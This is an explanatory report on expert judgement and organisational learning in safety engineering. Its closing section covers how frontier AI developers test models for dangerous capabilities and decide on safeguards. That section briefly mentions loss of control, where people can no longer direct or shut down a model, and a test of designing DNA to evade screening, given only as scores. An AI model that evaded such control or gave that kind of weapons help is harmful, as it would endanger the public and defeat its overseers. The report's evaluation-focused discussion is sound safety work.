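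Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Wright and colleagues describe a 1985 evaluation of the US National Weather Service, in which forecasters' probabilities were more accurate than those from the available statistical techniques for some types of weather. The forecasters had a great deal of data, including the output of those techniques, and soon found out whether they had been right. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but another study found them no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occur. The researchers suggested that the dealers had no reason to watch closely.

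Feedback can also mislead people who act on their predictions. Wright and colleagues repeat the example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. When those customers tip badly, the waiter concludes that he is a good judge of customers. Similarly, if a safety engineer predicts that a pipe will crack and the company replaces it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

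It isn't clear that training can make up for missing experience. Rae and Alexander cite evidence that practice questions with feedback reduce systematic errors and overconfidence. But in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (2025), Martin and Mandel report that participants' calibration didn't improve even though they got a score after every answer and were told after each block of questions how over- or underconfident they had been.

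### Several experts and a test

Organisations often ask several experts and average their answers. If two people guess that a jar of 250 marbles holds 240 and 270, their errors are 10 and 20, but their average of 255 is off by 5, because one guessed too low and the other too high. If they had guessed 230 and 240, the average would be off by 15, which is no better on average than choosing one guess at random. Averaging is therefore a fairly safe policy, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions, such as neural networks or "fuzzy" algorithms, produce better forecasts.

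The way the analyst puts the question also affects the estimate. Experts who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, so it is better to ask for upper and lower limits first. If a description of the system has a lot of detail about operator error and little about mechanical failure, experts tend to give an answer dominated by operator error.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative to simple averaging. His "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The European Union and the NRC used it in the 1990s for studies of nuclear accidents, including one on how radioactive material would spread through the atmosphere. It works like this:

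1. The analyst prepares test questions from the experts' own field, often about ten, whose answers the experts don't know. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.
2. For each question, every expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true answer is below the lowest value, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 percent chance that it is below the highest. An expert might answer 100, 250 and 600 for the beef samples.
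3. These values mark out four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. The analyst counts how many fell in each and calculates a calibration score.
4. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
5. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight at all. The analyst sets the cut-off at the level that gives the combined estimate the best score on the test.
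6. The experts answer the real questions in the same form, and the analyst takes the weighted average of their probability distributions.

The last step should average the distributions rather than the three values. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6. That range looks precise, but both experts think the answer almost certainly lies outside it. Averaging the distributions gives weight to both experts' ranges.

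### Scoring ten answers

For the calibration score, let N be the number of questions, sₖ the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ the share that should have fallen there (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

adding up the four intervals and counting an empty one as zero. T is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

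Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true answers fall in the expert's four intervals, in order. Then T = 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 20 × (0.555 − 0.243) = 6.2, and the score is about 0.10. The table compares this expert with three others.

| True answers in the four intervals | Inside the 90 percent range | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
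| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 5, 4 | 6 of 10 | 14.7 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Two of these experts each had six of the ten true answers inside their ranges, but one scores far worse because nine of the ten were above that expert's middle estimates. The model gives lower scores to experts who consistently guess too low or too high. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) describes a common alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, as more forgiving because it is insensitive to this bias.

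With so few questions, the chi-squared distribution is only an approximation. For the expert with 2, 3, 3 and 2, an exact calculation gives a calibration score of about 0.06 instead of 0.10. This error is small compared with the differences between experts. If their information scores were equal, this expert would get about 20,000 times the weight of the one in the bottom row. So in practice, the classical model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two members of the panel.

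### How the weighted panels performed

Most experts do badly on calibration tests. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 0.05, though only about 5 percent of well-calibrated experts should score that low.

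Some of them may have scored badly by chance. The score assumes that the questions are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, and one surprising event can then make an expert wrong about all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 for this reason. It also estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three real social science studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. So the share of badly calibrated experts is probably lower than three-quarters, though we can't tell by how much.

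Even if most experts are overconfident, a panel may do well if the analyst can identify the members who aren't. In early comparisons the classical model beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons scored the results with the model's own formula, on the same questions used to set the weights.

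For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated the weights from 80 percent of the questions and scored the result on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold two back, and they averaged the results over all 45. The classical model beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues added 16 studies, raising the count to 42 of 49. If the earlier results hadn't changed, the classical model must have won in all 16 new studies.

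The model won these comparisons because its ranges were narrower, although its calibration was slightly worse. Its calibration score on the held-back questions averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is not bad, but testing on two or three questions at a time can't reveal much overconfidence. Colson and Cooke found that the model's information score was about twice that of equal weighting, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Whether narrower ranges are worth slightly worse calibration depends on the decision, and a regulator planning for the worst plausible release of radioactive gas might reasonably prefer the wider range.

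Earlier tests had given conflicting results. One found that the classical model did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out luck. Two researchers later found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the work to 40. These tests left out one question at a time, and Cooke argues that this is unfair to any method that learns from the answers. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68 percent, leaving only 32 percent for the omitted tail. The reverse happens when the analyst leaves out a head, so the method always looks worse than it is.

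Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were real or due to chance. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had answers from many real ones, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the differences were due to chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5 percent of the shuffled panels' scores in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no real differences between experts.

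Weighting experts seems to help less when the aim is a single best estimate. A plain average of the experts' middle values had errors about 1.65 times as large as those from the middle value of the classical model's combined distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted distribution. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those ranges into a distribution, which doesn't require testing the experts.

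### Whether the test predicts the real answer

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who study judgement and forecasting, object that the test measures the wrong skill. As Rae and Alexander summarise the argument, success on questions with known answers depends largely on skill at expressing uncertainty. A person who knows little about reactors but gives sensibly wide ranges could outscore a reactor specialist who gives narrow ones. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to expect that person to do better on the real question.

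*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also argues that ten questions are too few. It calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration rather than accuracy, and that there is no reason to think good calibration on the test questions would disappear on the real ones. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he also complained that his critics had ignored the extensive public data on how experts had performed. In *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments can determine whether unequal weights are useful.

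The later shuffling test supports Cooke on one point, because it shows that differences between experts usually persist from one test question to the next. But it pools 49 studies, so it doesn't show that ten questions are enough to pick the right expert in any single study. A study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 questions, suggests that ten often aren't enough. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them had anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions the analyst left out.

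None of this can settle whether experts who do well on test questions also do well on the real ones. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the true answers to the real questions rarely become known, so almost all of the evidence comes from using performance on some test questions to predict performance on others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results might not extend to the real questions if the differences between experts come from something peculiar to the test.

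The risk is smallest when the two sets of questions are alike. In the study of how radioactive material spreads, analysts could ask experts about quantities that researchers can measure outdoors and then about similar ones that nobody has measured. Few of the 49 panels dealt with the safety of engineered systems. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists panels on errors by air traffic controllers and flight crews, airport safety and underground gas pipes, but also on volcanoes, invasive fish and grants for children's health insurance.

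### Rare accidents and developing faults

Tests like the classical model's cannot check an estimate that a reactor core will melt once in a million years. The model's questions test 90 percent ranges, which should miss one time in ten, so even a short test reveals serious overconfidence. Under the 3/n rule, checking statements that should be wrong only once in a million times would require an expert to make three million of them without a mistake. Experts also get almost no feedback on such estimates.

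Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who gives a probability this low is in practice endorsing the design and the process that produced it. The endorsement can be valuable, particularly from someone who has rejected other designs. But an analyst who enters it in a fault tree beside the measured failure rate of a pump is wrongly treating it as a measurement.

Recognising that something is going wrong is a different task from estimating a probability. The nuclear shift manager who asked whether a weld failure in one reactor might also have occurred in the other didn't need a probability. Operators deal with small anomalies all the time and often find out what caused them, so they come much closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Strigini, drawing on the psychologist James Reason, explains that experts have a large store of rules for familiar problems and are good at recognising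 which kind of problem they face. Their typical error is to apply a familiar rule to the wrong situation. When no rule fits and they have to reason from scratch, they seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else.

This skill also depends on accurate cues. In the Norwegian simulator, every crew with a false valve indication failed to act in time. The skill also needs its own tests, which a good calibration score can't replace. Researchers could put faults into simulated plant data and count the faults experts catch and the false alarms they raise.

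Experts may be able to recognise a developing fault even if they can't estimate the probability of a rare accident. Managers confuse these two abilities when they dismiss a warning because the engineer can't put a number on it. Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger before the Challenger launch, but the effect of cold on the O-rings was the kind of local cause that Rae and Alexander think experts can judge. Managers would make the same mistake if they accepted an engineer's figure of one in a billion because he has a good record of finding faults.

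## Whether organisations remember and use past experience

No engineer lives through enough serious accidents to learn much from them directly, but an organisation can pool the experience of thousands of people over decades. It can keep that experience in people's memories, in written records, or in the designs and rules it changed as a result.

People take what they know with them when they retire or change jobs. Vinit Desai, who studies organisational learning, said in a University of Colorado Denver news release that after a failure, managers may replace an entire workforce instead of learning from what went wrong. Records outlast the staff, but somebody has to look for them and recognise that they apply. For example, the NRC's files on boric acid didn't help the inspectors who saw rust at Davis-Besse.

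A changed design keeps working after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. Passengers benefit from rounded windows even if the airline's engineers have never heard of the Comet. But a later team may remove the change because it looks pointless, as could happen to the power-up test in the coolant sensor example. A change may also never reach everyone who needs it. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) mentions that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that investigators of the 2000 crash found Air France hadn't made them.

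### Failures and successes in rocket launches

Rockets fail often enough for researchers to study learning statistically. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) examined how the chance that an orbital launch would fail depended on the earlier failures and successes of the company or government launching it. The sample covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while earlier successes brought little improvement.

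They also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, organisations would keep 56 percent of the knowledge from a failure after five years, and less than 1 percent of the knowledge from a success. The yearly rates are the ones that best fit the launch results, not measurements of what engineers remembered.

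*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that part of this pattern may be a statistical illusion. Suppose a rocket's results are pure chance, and it happens to have three successes, a failure, four successes, another failure and a success. Among the first four launches, none of which has a failure before it, only the fourth fails. It also has the most successes before it, so success seems to lead to failure. The fourth and fifth launches both come after three successes, but the fourth has no earlier failure and fails, while the fifth has one and succeeds, so failure seems to improve later results. A regression that includes running totals of both successes and failures makes comparisons like these throughout the data, and tends to show learning from failure where there is none.

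The paper tested this on 1,000 sets of random results, each with 1,000 attempts and a 1 percent chance of failure. Most of the sets showed statistically significant "learning". It then applied the same method to 41,704 liver transplants at 99 US centres, where about 1.2 percent of patients died within a day:

| Data | Apparent fall in the next patient's risk for each earlier death at the centre |
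|---|---|
| Real transplants | 0.17 percentage points |
| Randomly assigned deaths | 0.35 percentage points |

So the method found half as much apparent learning in the real hospitals' data as in randomly generated data. With a method that avoids this problem, the risk at the next transplant after a death was 0.74 percentage points higher, and earlier deaths made no clear difference.

Madsen and Desai's model included both running totals, so this criticism applies directly to it. Their conclusion could still be right, since other features of their model may have reduced the bias, and the critique is not a claim that organisations don't learn from failure. The critique's own test covers only the ten previous transplants at a centre. A hospital may need longer than that to investigate a death and change its practice, and two deaths in a row could have the same cause.

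### Airline accidents with different causes

Haunschild and Sullivan asked whether airlines learn more when their accidents have varied causes. They studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident involved death, serious injury or substantial damage, and an incident was a less serious event that affected or could have affected safety.

Some of these events had a single cause, as when a Delta flight attendant who hadn't sat down was seriously hurt in turbulence in 1995. Others had many causes. In a 1997 Southwest accident, birds stalled an engine, the pilot rejected the take-off improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.

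The researchers sorted causes into 23 categories and measured their variety as

H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An event with one cause scores zero. Two mechanical faults and a pilot error score 0.64, and a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error score 1.10. Haunschild and Sullivan then compared an airline's scores over three years with its rate of accidents and incidents in the following year, which averaged about 4 per 100,000 departures.

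Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had fewer events afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average. For variety across all of an airline's events, the reduction was 1.66, about two-fifths of the average. Having had many errors of one type didn't reduce later errors of that type, except where the earlier events had only one cause.

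An airline executive gave the researchers an example. One of his airline's pilots took off without de-icing and had an accident. Within a year, mechanics who had checked a warning light forgot to put covers back on the engines, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Because the two accidents were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common instead of blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that everyone was hurrying to get flights out on time.

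The detailed results fit this explanation. After more varied events, airlines had fewer errors by pilots, ground crew, flight attendants and mechanics, but no fewer by air traffic controllers, whom an airline can't retrain. However, the variety of an airline's events was closely correlated with their number (0.82), so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The benefit also didn't extend to the largest carriers. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organisations have trouble using complex information. Alternatively, these carriers may have already seen so many kinds of failure that a little more variety added nothing.

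*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also lists this study among those with a questionable method. But Haunschild and Sullivan counted only events from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends, so their results are probably less distorted than those for rockets.

Airlines became safer over a longer period. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Better aircraft, new rules and more experienced crews could all have contributed, so the accident rate can't show how much of the improvement depended on remembering past accidents.

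### Near misses that airlines act on

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but did not. Airlines have far more near misses than accidents, so near misses should offer many lessons. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether airlines learn from them. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that the study's data covered 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, and that airlines improved after both their own accidents and other airlines' accidents.

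According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, near misses led to improvement only when the event fitted a category the industry already recognised and people knew that such events had caused accidents before. An airline that learns this way gets better at preventing the kinds of accident it already knows about, but will probably miss a new danger until somebody is hurt.

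Airlines need some way of choosing what to investigate. Madsen told Claims Journal that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. At that rate, an airline with 2,000 flights a day would have about 1,360 such flights to investigate each day. Starting with the categories that have killed people is sensible, though the airline could also investigate a small random sample of the rest.

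Even good data on near misses can be hard to interpret. According to Georgetown University, a month of surveillance at four US airports recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, but none collided.

| Airport | Near collisions | Interactions between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
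| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Memphis had nearly six times JFK's rate. Its crews and controllers may have been running a greater risk of collision, or they may have been unusually good at moving aircraft close together. Five events in a month may also be partly bad luck.

In March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest 737 landing at Burbank used a steep, fast approach that had worked before, although the runway was short for the aircraft. This time the 737 went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. The airline could have learned from earlier landings that crews were stopping with little runway left, but its records showed only that those flights had arrived.

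### Why a lucky escape can look like success

Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that people fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. They tested this in two experiments, which they and Madsen later described in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

In the first, business students, NASA employees and space contractors rated a fictional manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and hadn't investigated a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions but was given one of three endings: the mission went well, the flaw caused trouble and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position, or the flaw caused trouble and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the lucky manager's decisions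 as highly as the successful manager's, evidently judging them by the outcome.

In the second experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. One forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe storm, and such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving meant a 38 percent chance of losing the rover. Dillon and Tinsley gave all the students the failure data, but told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others.

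Some of that difference may be reasonable, because surviving storms is evidence that storms are less dangerous than the forecast implies. A student who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 40 percent or 10 percent would start with an average estimate of 25 percent, and should lower it to about 17 percent after three storms without damage. That change might persuade someone who was almost willing to drive, but it seems too small to explain why six times as many people took the risk.

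People can also read a near miss as a warning. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* calls the first kind "resilient", because people credit their precautions, and the second "vulnerable", because they can see that they were lucky. The same event can be interpreted either way. In experiments about hurricanes, people who learned of an earlier storm that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who were given no information about an earlier storm. This effect disappeared when the description included some visible damage.

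According to AIHA, safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. But Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that professional risk experts also took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes, so training may not be enough to prevent this.

Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, and evidence from real ones is more mixed. In *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, Shum and Xin (2022) used a phone app to record how people drove before and after near-accidents. After a near-accident, drivers covered 13 fewer kilometres and used highways 43 percent less. Dillon's *Close encounters* also describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state shortly before Hurricane Fran approached. The researchers found no "cry wolf" effect on evacuation.

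The drivers had felt how close they came to being hurt, but a manager who reads about a near miss usually learns mainly that it ended safely. The Lion Air crew who saved their 737 MAX the day before it crashed left the off-duty pilot's advice out of their report. If they had included a sentence on what would have happened without him, the flight would have been much harder to treat as a success. According to strategy+business, NASA did only a minimal investigation of the foam that came off Atlantis's tank the year before Columbia was lost, because the Atlantis mission had succeeded.

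### NASA's lessons-learned database

NASA has tried to preserve its experience in a searchable database, the Lessons Learned Information System. NASA managers are supposed to consult it when planning a project and add to it during the work. Two audits ten years apart found that few did.

GAO surveyed NASA's programme and project managers for its 2002 audit, after the agency lost two Mars probes in 1999. It found that managers didn't routinely identify, collect or share lessons, and that many didn't know what other centres and programmes had learned. They said they lacked time and found the database hard to search. Some also thought NASA was intolerant of mistakes, which could discourage people from recording them where the whole agency could read them. The Los Angeles Times' *Curious Outsiders Get the Jump on NASA* similarly suggests that presenting a spotless history in public may have made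 NASA less able to heed its mistakes.

In 2012 NASA's inspector general reported that project managers still rarely consulted the database or contributed to it, and that most of NASA's centres had added very little for several years. Managers called it outdated, awkward to use or unhelpful. The auditors also blamed inconsistent policy and weak monitoring. One centre, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, had made a standing committee responsible for writing up lessons.

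Low use also makes the database less useful. If few managers add lessons, a search is less likely to find anything relevant, and other managers have less reason to try. A better search engine would help only if the database contained relevant lessons and the manager already suspected a problem.

The audits measured use of the database, not NASA's memory as a whole. Engineers may have asked a colleague instead, which the safety practitioners in the 2017 survey would probably have preferred. But engineers have to know whom to ask, which is hardest when the lesson comes from another centre.

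### Events that nuclear plants have to review

Nuclear operators have a shared system for sending lessons from one plant to others. It grew out of a warning that failed to reach Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, the plant where the cavity in the reactor lid was later found. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its customers new instructions. None had reached Three Mile Island by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open there. Operators again cut back the cooling, and about half the core melted.

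Afterwards the NRC required plants to have procedures for passing operating experience to their staff. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects event reports, picks out the important ones and sends them to every plant. For the most serious, it adds recommendations that each plant must act on, and its visiting teams check what the plant did. The International Atomic Energy Agency also requires operators to learn from events at other plants and in other industries.

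Unlike NASA's database, this arrangement brings lessons to people who didn't know they needed them, and somebody outside the plant asks how they responded. It also takes more work, because staff at every plant must assess events, most of which turn out not to apply to them.

People can be obliged to respond to a past lesson and still not recognise the danger. In 1988 the NRC required operators of reactors like Davis-Besse to set up programmes against boric acid corrosion. Davis-Besse's staff had a procedure on paper, but they didn't connect it with the rust in the filters while acid was eating through the reactor lid. The nuclear shift managers Hayes studied also made little use of their incident reporting system.

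Reactor safety has improved since 1979, but operators also changed their training, equipment and control rooms over the same period, so the effect of sharing reports would be difficult to isolate. Any study that tried to do so by counting past failures could have the same statistical problem as the rocket study.

### Reusing an analysis after a software change

Engineers routinely need to draw on earlier safety analysis when they change software in a system that regulators or customers have already accepted. Repeating the whole analysis for every change would be impractical, so they carry out a change impact analysis, in which they trace what the change could affect and decide which earlier conclusions still hold.

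Suppose the manufacturer of the airliner with the coolant sensor wants its power converter to start two seconds sooner. An engineer finds the lines of code to be changed, then the requirements, tests and hazard-log entries linked to them. One of those entries relies on the power-up test, which works only if the pump is still off. If the faster start-up switches on the pump before the test has finished, coolant will move the flap and the sensor will no longer read zero. The engineer must redo the part of the fault tree that depends on the test, but can keep the fire specialist's severity rating. The search will miss the hazard-log entry if nobody has linked the test to the hazard.

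Practitioners find this work hard. Gleirscher and Nyokabi summarise 14 interviews by Borg and colleagues, in which engineers distrusted old analyses, struggled to understand why they were doing new ones, and felt overwhelmed by the information they had to process. De la Vara and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners and found that the available software tools gave too little support.

Engineers often have good reason to distrust an old analysis. Even if it is correct, they can't tell unless they can see which version of the system it covered and what its author assumed. Without that information, they must either repeat the work or accept the conclusion on faith, and they are more likely to accept it when the schedule is tight. Better tools could help them find the linked documents faster, but couldn't supply assumptions that nobody wrote down.

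### An old conclusion in a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because its navigation software, reused from Ariane 4, relied on a conclusion that had been correct for the older rocket. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had protected some conversions against numbers that were too large, but not this one, because Ariane 4 could never reach a high enough horizontal speed at that stage of a launch to exceed the limit.

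Ariane 5 followed a different path and built up horizontal speed much faster. About 37 seconds into the flight, the number exceeded the limit and the navigation computer shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had already failed for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and the engineers had kept it partly because it had worked well on Ariane 4. The inquiry board found that nobody had tested the navigation system with Ariane 5's flight path, and that the reason for leaving the conversion unprotected was hard to find in the documents.

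Remembering more of Ariane 4's successful flights would have made Ariane 5's engineers more confident without making the rocket safer. They needed to remember the condition under which the software had been judged safe. An engineer who had read "safe as long as horizontal speed stays below this value" could have checked that value against Ariane 5's flight path in minutes. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying similarly gave people false confidence in its safety.

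Past experience is therefore most useful when the cause behind it still operates in the new system and someone has to check that it does. For the coolant sensor, the hazard log would need a note next to the power-up test that the old jam rate applies only while the coolant and pipes stay similar.

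## How frontier AI developers decide on release

Frontier AI developers have little service experience to draw on because they replace their models quickly. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has its own tests, its experience with earlier models, and the opinions of experts who have tried to get dangerous help from the new model.

Unlike a pump or a seal, a model can be dangerous because it works well, if its user wants to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. It can also do things nobody asked for. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. They can still release a model that has crossed a threshold if they judge the safeguards good enough. So each release involves at least two hazard decisions, one about what the model can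 do and one about whether the safeguards will work.

### Who tests, advises and decides

Anthropic does most of its testing in-house and describes the process in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Staff test several versions of a model during training, then judge the version they intend to release, taking into account the trend across earlier versions. Outside evaluators also test the model, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to release it. According to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a secondary summary, specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

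Anthropic publishes a system card with each release and, periodically, a risk report covering all its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review that takes place before the company's own staff start using a model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explicitly separates advice from decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

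A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might stop holding. The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software in Ariane 5 needed this kind of record. OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether the risk report on its most capable models needs updating.

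The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level". Once a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the case before general release.

At all three companies, outsiders can supply evidence and raise objections, but the company decides. OpenAI says it "may" ask independent experts to test a model or advise the Safety Advisory Group, but it doesn't commit to doing so. An aircraft manufacturer also does most of the checking of its own designs, but it can't issue its own type certificate.

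### What a test score can settle

Developers define the thresholds in words. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, covers models that give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known biological or chemical threats. No test measures this directly, so the company tests related skills and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached the threshold.

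OpenAI says that a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has it. Even a low score is provisional because someone may later find a way to get the model to perform better, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. It also uses expert testers and outside evaluations, and its finding reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, OpenAI calls most of its tiers exploratory.

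Anthropic's September card has a good example of how little a fixed score may decide. Three automated tests concerned the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| Test | Level fixed in advance | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | All five criteria for all ten viruses | All five criteria for one virus |

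The model passed the fixed level on two tests and fell far short on the third. Anthropic had little confidence in the third test because its automatic grading could reject workable approaches and accept unworkable ones, and the company plans to drop the test. Anthropic concluded from all the evidence that the model "may" have crossed the lower threshold. It then treated the model as if it had, applying real-time filters, access controls and protection against model theft.

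OpenAI has handled doubt in the same way, treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This rule matters more than any of the scores because it reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced in 1986. Anyone who wants weaker safeguards has to show that the model can't do the dangerous thing.

### The higher biology threshold and Claude Mythos 5.2

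On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

Anthropic found that the model had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons rather than known ones. Under the September card's definition, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The team would have to be able to do everything from design to deployment.

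The company can't test this directly, so it gives people demanding research tasks and has experts grade the results. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card.

Some of the results point towards the threshold. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours the participants had.

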